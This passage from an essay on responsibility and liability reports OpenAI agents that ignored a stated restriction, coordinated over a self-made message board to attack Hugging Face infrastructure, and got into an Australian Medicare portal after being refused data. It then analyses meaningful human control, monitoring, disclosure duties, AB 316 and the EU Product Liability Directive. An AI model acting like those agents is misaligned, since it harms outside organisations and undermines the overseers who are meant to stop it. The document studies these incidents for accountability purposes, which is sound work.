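In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, which would be impossible with tens of thousands of agents.

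- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

The agents did badly on tracking. They were instructed to exploit only one specified flaw and repeated this restriction in their written reasoning, but it rarely changed what they did. In one of the small exceptions, an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation.

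OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the models could have tracked human reasons better. When OpenAI tested them with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and other researchers should repeat them. If the result holds, OpenAI had a deliberate way to make such attacks much rarer, so the tendency met the intentional-modifiability condition. OpenAI had a legitimate reason not to use this method, because it wanted to see what the models could do without restraint, but it therefore needed to be surer of its remaining protections.

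The tracing condition probably failed as well. On-call staff knew about the message board in June and saw no need to stop the run. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the board's existence or significance. As far as the published accounts show, nobody both understood what the agents could do together and had the authority to act on it.

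This condition concerns whether a suitable person is in place, unlike tracing in the drunk-driver sense, which concerns whether somebody made a bad choice beforehand. OpenAI did not meet the condition, but responsibility can still be traced to its earlier decision to resume testing. OpenAI therefore cannot plead that it lacked meaningful human control, because it was responsible for ensuring that control before it started the agents.

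### Conduct that arises among many agents

OpenAI could argue more plausibly that nobody designed the attack. It attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". METR found that the agents together achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, partly because some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. A developer that tested one agent at a time would not have seen this cooperation.

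The argument weakens once one considers who decided how many agents to run. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a message board, and that a developer launches 30,000 agents. If they act independently, the chance that at least one starts a board is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>30,000</sup> ≈ 95%.

After that, the agents no longer act independently, because any agent that finds the board may join. METR examined 533 agents that had been active on the real board for some hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Behaviour that is very rare in one agent can therefore be almost certain in a large group, and the developer chooses how large the group is. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate, and had seen agents exchange messages without permission.

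Unlike Ropohl's motorway jam, which no single driver could have prevented, the attack came entirely from agents that OpenAI had started on its own computers. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, although the attackers' lack of useful results may have contributed. The drop is fairly good evidence that ending the run earlier would have prevented most of the damage.

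OpenAI could therefore have changed the outcome, because it had the power to stop the whole run. Whether it was to blame also depends on the knowledge condition, since nobody can be expected to stop an attack that they have no reason to suspect. OpenAI's own report counts against it on this condition. The company writes that its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It already used such monitoring in July, but mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff. It had not applied the method widely to research, where it had switched off other safeguards.

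### Many hands

Other people also contributed, an example of what Waelbers calls the problem of many hands. ExploitGym had presented a test in which, by the paper's own estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. The supplier of the software store had sold a product with flaws it did not know about, and some Hugging Face users had left their login details on the public internet.

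Lenk's reply, that nobody's share of responsibility shrinks because others have one too, fits this case well. The test's creators had disclosed its defect, so OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks or watched the agents that received them. The supplier and the careless users made the attack easier, but they did not know the agents existed, and only OpenAI could have ended the run.

Responsibility is harder to assign when separate organisations share the work, because together they may meet every condition for it while none meets them all alone. For example, a laboratory might send a new model to an outside evaluator, which runs its tests on a contractor's computers. The laboratory knows that the model cheated during training, the contractor sees strange network traffic, and the evaluator can stop the test. If they do not talk to each other, the laboratory can say that it could not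 stop the test, the contractor that it did not know what the traffic meant, and the evaluator that nobody had warned it.

The division of work among the three organisations does not create a real responsibility gap, because they agreed to it and could have agreed at the same time on who must pass on warnings and who may stop a test. The laboratory has the strongest duty to insist on those terms, because it made the model and knows most about it. OpenAI had a similar problem inside one company, where it was easier to solve.

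In a smaller case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Misconfiguration is an ordinary human error, so Anthropic would have had difficulty blaming the breaches on its models' unpredictability.

### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal had the harmless task of researching public spending on medicines. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent asked for certain data, was refused, and then got into an old portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but the government believes it did not reach any personal data.

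The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, when it was reviewing old training activity after the attack on Hugging Face, and notified Services Australia on 10 September. The whole delay was 84 days, made up of two parts:

- 54 days before OpenAI noticed
- 30 days before it told anybody in Australia

OpenAI failed in two separate ways. During the first period, it did not know what its agent had done, and its fault was monitoring the agent too little. During the second, it knew and did not disclose it. A developer has complete control over whether it sends an email, however unpredictable its model is, so the duty to disclose easily satisfies the intentional-modifiability condition.

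OpenAI also chose a poor address for its email, a general inbox that researchers use to report security flaws and that staff check once a day. The message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages showing that the government caused some of the delay. But OpenAI had better contacts available, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email.

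At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response to the breach "not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*) and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

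Both explanations are understandable, since a company that reports every suspicion will raise false alarms, and the technicians who run a portal are the right people to repair it. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. It also had to answer to more people than the technicians. A government needs to know when a foreign company's agent has entered its systems, because it may want to warn other agencies, inform the public or change the law.

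### When a developer must tell

OpenAI informed Hugging Face much more quickly, on the day it found the connection, and told the public the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was looking for the attacker. Nobody was investigating the breach in Australia, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

That makes early notice more important in the Australian case. A victim who does not know of an attack cannot investigate it, repair the damage or complain. Holmen's case raised the same problem.

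A third incident suggests that unclear procedures were not the only reason for OpenAI's silence. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

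OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The lack of a standard reasonably excuses uncertainty about minor cases, such as an agent that cheats on a test and affects nobody outside the company. But a developer does not need a standard to know that it should tell a system's owner about an intrusion.

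A sensible rule would start the first deadline when a developer has good reason to suspect that its agent has entered someone else's system. Starting it only once the developer is certain would reward slow investigation. A developer that had not noticed an intrusion could not meet a deadline that began with it, though the developer might still be accountable for poor monitoring.

### What the developers and Australia changed

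OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to the training and testing of its most capable models. If an alarm reaches the responsible teams and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, although it could run tens of thousands of agents, OpenAI was still building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once and working out who may decide to pause or restart a test.

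OpenAI now promises to notify those affected even when it does not fully understand what happened. Kwon told the hearing that the company had reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day to review old records. Știrile ProTV reports that it postponed the release of a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Australian breaches became public. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its records and told the hearing that it had found no similar breach in Australia.

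A pause prevents harm only while it lasts, so the conditions for ending it matter more than the pause itself. OpenAI had also paused some tests in early July, and resumed them after fixing the known flaws. One remedy is to require a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. If one had been required before the restart on 7 July, someone would have had to explain why agents that had found one way out would not find another.

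The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. In METR's own investigation, OpenAI had to answer questions about what its agents did, but the agreed scope excluded both of these questions.

OpenAI has faced no penalty in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. No court has ruled on this, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review but did not publish its findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI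 safety reporting". The government also plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection. This is reasonable because they would otherwise have a motive to hide breaches that nobody else could discover.

The review also recommended considering a new criminal offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful activities and the company has failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would have to show that the company left out a precaution it should have taken, but not that anyone there wanted the intrusion or could have predicted that particular one.

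Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. Taken literally, this would abolish the knowledge condition, but an offence based on reasonable steps would keep a weaker form of it, because a company could defend itself by showing that it had no reason to expect this kind of harm. OpenAI might have had this defence for the agent that entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, depending on what its staff had learnt from the forbidden internet access in May. Its defence would have been much weaker for the tests it resumed on 7 July.

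## Two liability laws: California's AB 316 and the EU Product Liability Directive

Australia's proposed offence would punish companies, but people injured by an AI system usually need money for treatment and lost income. Two recent laws affect whether they get it. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one argument AI developers might use in court. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further by making software developers liable for defective products without proof of fault.

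### The defence that AB 316 removes

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46* to California law. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's first version covered only those who developed or used the system. The final text also covers those who modified it, such as a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and passes it on.

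Few defendants seem to have tried this argument. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for senators before their vote, mentions no defendant who had succeeded with it. Its one example is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

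Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as a ban on all evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 senators amended the bill to clarify which defences remain. A defendant may still present evidence on:

- **causation**, for example that the plaintiff would have suffered the injury anyway;
- **foreseeability**, for example that no developer could have expected harm of this kind;
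- **comparative fault**, meaning that another person or organisation was partly to blame.

The law therefore rejects Matthias's conclusion but lets a developer use one of his premises, the knowledge condition. A developer can't argue that nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does because the machine acted by itself. But it can still present evidence that it had no way to predict what the machine would do, and a jury may find that it took reasonable care. A skilled lawyer will probably turn many arguments about autonomy into arguments about foreseeability.

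The bar matters more for comparative fault. If a jury could assign 30% of the fault for a $1 million injury to the chatbot, nobody would pay that $300,000, because a chatbot has no money. The section allows evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", but a defendant who counted the chatbot as one would in effect be raising the barred defence.

AB 316 creates no new duty. The plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for a claim, which is why the law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". Early drafts of another California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection in injury suits if a private body had certified their models. That protection could help developers more than AB 316 hurts them, because negligence suits usually depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care.

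### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and counts software as a product (Article 4). Its recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs that explain the legislators' intentions, list AI systems as an example of software and treat software the same whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", which may help it in California but would not help it much under the directive's definition.

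However, the recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had wrongly recommended applying a horseradish poultice for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot's developer could argue that a harmful answer is also just bad advice. The comparison is imperfect, because the newspaper only printed advice that a columnist wrote, whereas the software itself produces a chatbot's answers when it runs. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which supports the injured person's case. Still, whether the exclusion covers a chatbot's answers is the most serious legal uncertainty for anyone whom a chatbot harms with words alone.

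Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. The recitals rule out claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. Holmen could not use the Directive against a false accusation of murder, and a company such as Hugging Face could not use it after a break-in. The executive in Matthias's example who missed a meeting because of the lift could not claim either, since he lost only money, but a child injured by the robot dog could.

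The Directive does not apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a small model is exempt. The Directive may still apply to a company that publishes model weights free of charge to attract paying customers, because the release can be part of its business.

### Control after the sale

The 1985 law suited products that are finished when they leave the factory, which language models are not. In *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for these models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note that companies change parameters, safety features and system prompts after release. The system a regulator inspects may therefore have changed a week later.

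The Directive deals with this through the concept of the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises updates or other changes, or if it is able to supply updates. Under Article 7, a court assesses the product's safety at the moment it left the manufacturer's control, which for a hosted chatbot may not have happened yet. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is normally excused if it shows that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

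The rule on missing updates treats omissions much as the intentional-modifiability condition does. The Directive does not require anyone to publish updates, but a manufacturer that could have repaired a dangerous product and did not cannot argue in its defense that the danger developed later. If the manufacturer provides the repair and the owner fails to install it, the manufacturer is not liable on this ground.

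A developer that publishes a model's weights can still put a corrected version online, so it arguably still has the ability to supply updates and remains in control. If courts instead decide that it gave up control on publication, they will assess the model's safety as of that day, and the developer will not be liable for failing to repair it later. A company could then reduce its liability by making itself unable to correct its mistakes, which is the excuse that the argument from self-imposed inability rejects. Courts would do better to adopt the broader reading, under which a developer that can supply updates is still in control.

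Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The recitals go further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Sparrow excused programmers for what a learning weapon does on its own, but European legislators treated an ordinary product's ability to behave unexpectedly as its designer's choice.

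Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it also counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. This test tracks danger more closely than the Commission's computing threshold for modifiers under the AI Act.

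### What an injured person has to prove

Under the EU directive, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to show what the developer should have done instead. This removes an obstacle for victims in the example of one harmful reply in 100,000 conversations, who could not prove that retraining would have prevented their harm because the reply was drawn at random.

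Proving that a model with billions of parameters is defective could cost more than the claim is worth, so the EU directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, such as the recitals' example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

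A further presumption covers complex technology. If claimants face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, they need only show that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a reason for such difficulties and add that claimants need not explain the AI system's particular characteristics. The developer may rebut all these presumptions.

Under the Directive, warnings and terms of use count for less than they did in the American cases. The recitals state that a warning cannot make a defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. Article 15 forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability by contract. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes helped OpenAI against Walters, but in a European injury case a court would weigh it alongside many other circumstances.

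### The development-risk defence

The Directive keeps a form of the knowledge condition. Under the "development-risk defence" in Article 11, manufacturers are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The 1985 law applied this test at the time of sale. The new Directive also refers to the period during which the manufacturer controlled the product, so a developer that keeps a model online has to follow new research.

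How much knowledge the law expects was the issue in the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain had worded the defence in terms of what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The court dismissed the complaint, because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply the wording wrongly, but it set out a demanding test:

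1. What counts is the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, and not the usual practice of the industry.
2. It does not matter what the particular producer knew.
3. The knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* explains the last condition with an example from the court's Advocate General, who advised the judges. He contrasted an American university's study in an international English-language journal with similar research that an academic in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. Hogan Lovells points out that digital search was then at an early stage. The example is less convincing now that a developer can find and translate the second study in minutes. An AI company's unpublished test results are a better example today, because its competitors cannot access them.

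This test gives developers much less time to react than a fair standard of blame would. The paper on the insecure-code experiments, published in February 2025, was free, online and in English, so under the court's test the knowledge was accessible almost at once. But a company that had not yet tested for the effect at that point was not necessarily careless.

The defence may not have protected even a company that trained on insecure code in 2024. It requires that the defect could not have been discovered, so having no reason to look for it is not enough. Anyone could have asked the model a few dozen harmless questions in 2024 and read the answers. The company could reply that the possible questions are endless and that nothing in the science of the time pointed to these. That reply has some force if the fault appears only in a strange format, but it is weak if the fault appears in 6% of answers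 to ordinary questions.

A 2001 English ruling on infected blood is the closest precedent for a harm that is predictable in general but not in a particular case. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. According to the legal newsletter Litigation Letter, both sides agreed that the virus was known to exist in blood generally. The suppliers could not tell which bags contained it, but the judge held that a producer who knows of a defect and keeps producing does so at its own risk. He also refused to consider whether the suppliers could have avoided the infections, though later English judges have been more willing to consider this.

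Like those suppliers, a developer that knows one conversation in a million will end in a harmful reply cannot identify that reply in advance. On the reasoning in the blood case, it would still have no development-risk defence. The ruling concerned the 1985 law and does not bind courts in the EU, but it shows that whether a producer could have prevented a particular harm may matter little once liability no longer depends on fault.

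The defence also varies between countries, because the Directive lets member states depart from it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. The practical difference may be small. In 2006 the employers' association BusinessEurope told the Commission that defendants had seldom used the 1985 law's defences and had succeeded with them even less often.

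### Where the Directive stood in December 2026

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany published its act on 27 October. German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Januschewsky complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December.

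The delay hurts injured people's position because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. In a country that has missed the deadline, a claimant can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive, as far as that law's wording allows, and may be able to sue the state for its delay. Both options are weaker than a claim against the developer under a clear national statute.

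Legislators also had to correct the starting date. The original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December and the old law to those placed before 9 December, so neither covered products placed on the market that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume that a developer's or user's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with claims outside the Product Liability Directive, such as a job applicant ranked last by a biased model, therefore still depend on national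 rules and other EU laws such as the GDPR.

### An injury from an update 14 months after sale

Suppose a company launches a household assistant, an app built on a language model, in January 2027. A woman buys it that month. In March 2028 the company updates the model. From then on, one in 50,000 of its answers about cleaning recommends mixing two products that together give off a toxic gas. The woman follows this advice and suffers permanent lung damage. Before the update, the company had asked the new model 10,000 questions about cleaning and found nothing wrong. That isn't surprising, because the chance of missing the fault was

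(1 − 1/50,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 82%.

With 150,000 questions, the company would have had a 95% chance of finding it.

**Under the Directive**, the woman has a good claim if the court accepts that the harmful answer is a fault in the software and not mere information. The public is entitled to expect a household assistant not to give advice that would poison the user, and she can show the court the conversation. The company cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose 14 months after the sale, because it supplied the update. The development-risk defence is also unlikely to succeed, since more of the same testing would have revealed the fault. The company may have tested as much as its competitors do, but that makes no difference.

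She has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company liable for it. Her right to claim also expires 10 years after the launch, in January 2037, or after 25 years, in January 2052, if a bodily injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this final time limit, but a routine update doesn't. This is a poor rule for software that a company keeps changing. If a routine update in 2038 caused the same injury, she would have no claim under the Directive, even though the company had caused the defect only recently, and she would have to rely on national negligence law.

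If the company had launched the app in November 2026, the 1985 law would normally apply, and it is less certain whether that law covers software. But according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules.

In California, AB 316 prevents the company from arguing that the model came up with the advice on its own. The woman still needs a ground for her claim, such as negligence, where the court would ask whether a reasonable company would have tested more. If a program could check each answer for one cent, checking the answers to 150,000 questions would cost $1,500, and the company would look careless for not doing it. A jury might excuse the company if a chemist had to check each answer for $5, which would bring the total to $750,000. The European claim does not depend on this cost.

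She could also claim that the app is defective, if the court treats it as a product. Her position would then be closer to the European one. Under a 1978 California decision, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The two laws also differ when somebody else contributed. Suppose the model had learnt the advice from a website that published it as a prank, and that the woman's losses are $300,000 for treatment and lost income and $200,000 for pain and suffering. Under the Directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the company owes her. If a Californian jury in a negligence case gives the website 20% of the fault, the company still owes all of the $300,000 but only its own share of the compensation for pain:

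$300,000 + 0.8 × $200,000 = $460,000.

Courts in either legal system may reduce her award if she was careless, for instance by ignoring a warning on the bottle. In California, she normally has two years to sue over the injury, but there is no general ten-year limit for products, so the 2038 update would not leave her without a product claim there.

### Why make developers pay without fault

The economic case for strict liability is that it influences decisions that courts cannot easily judge. Under negligence, developers pay only if they omit a precaution that the court knows about and considers reasonable, so inventing a better one does not reduce their liability. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that a careful company under a negligence rule also has no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it carries on, because it does not pay for the harm that occurs despite its care.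 Under strict liability, it pays for that harm and has to take it into account.

This argument fits language models unusually well, because the decision to release is the one that developers fully control. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example still gives ten harmful replies a day after every reasonable precaution, and one in ten of them leads to an injury that costs $200,000. The yearly cost is

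3,650 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $73 million.

Under negligence law, victims bear the full loss when reasonable care would not have prevented the harm. If the developer bears that loss instead, it has a financial reason to ask whether the product is worth releasing, to whom, and in what form. The California senators also rely on incentives in their analysis, but to support negligence law, which AB 316 leaves in place.

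Strict liability also spreads losses. If the chatbot has 5 million subscribers, the developer can cover the $73 million by charging each of them $14.60 more a year, which few would notice. Without liability, 365 people a year would lose $200,000 each, which would ruin many of them.

Finally, it seems fair that those who profit from a risk should pay for it. The recitals describe liability without fault as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technological production fairly. But subscribers also benefit from the chatbot, which is a reason to let the company pass the cost on to them through its prices.

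The Directive achieves only part of this, because it requires a defect. A court could treat each harmful reply as a defect, much as the English judge treated each infected bag of blood. Or it could reason that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and call the product defective only if it makes more frequent or more serious mistakes than the public is entitled to expect. Under the second approach, many of the 365 victims would receive nothing, and the Directive would work more like a negligence rule than its drafters intended.

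### The objections

Lenk distinguishes liability from moral guilt, and a judgment under the Directive is not a punishment and need not imply that anyone behaved badly. Some people object that it is unjust to make a company pay when it did nothing wrong, but somebody has to bear the loss, and the victim did nothing wrong either. The objection has more force for a very small developer, which may have few customers and little profit over which to spread a large award. The Directive lets small software firms agree by contract that a larger manufacturer using their software in its product won't reclaim the damages from them, but they remain liable to the injured person.

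The worry about innovation is more substantial. A developer that pays for all the harm its product causes does not receive all the benefits. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents injuries worth $500 million a year and causes others worth $80 million, while earning its developer $60 million. Society gains $420 million, but under full strict liability the developer loses $20 million and closes the service. Under a negligence rule, it would stay open. According to the recitals, however, clearer rules will encourage the use of new technology. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on how much of a product's benefit its developer can charge for. A government that wants to keep such a chatbot could subsidise it, which would be fairer than leaving injured people to bear the cost of their injuries.

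Insurance is harder to arrange for AI than for many other products. A fire in one house rarely affects a house in another city, so an insurer with 10,000 policies can predict its yearly losses quite well. A faulty update to an AI model reaches all its users at about the same time, so it can cause many losses at once. Insurers also have few past AI losses to base prices on, so they may limit their cover or refuse it. A developer without enough insurance may go bankrupt before it has paid everyone it owes.

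Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected payment is only $50 million. Even strict liability gives it little reason to spend more than that on prevention.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, offers a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of a much larger, uninsurable disaster. In the example, $950 million of the expected harm goes unpaid. If the same kind of failure can be expected to cause 20 smaller injuries that courts can compensate, each award should include an additional

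$950 million ÷ 20 = $47.5 million.

The company would then expect to pay for the whole risk, and would pay most of the money before any disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of event he has in mind, because the damage was limited but the agents' conduct suggested that worse damage was possible.

The proposal addresses a weakness in ordinary compensation, but courts would find it difficult to apply. They would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred or more. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a legislature would have to change the law before courts could impose them on careful developers. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $47.5 million for a $500,000 injury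 would be 95 times. If a dangerous model causes no smaller injuries before a disaster, there is no case in which a court could impose the damages.
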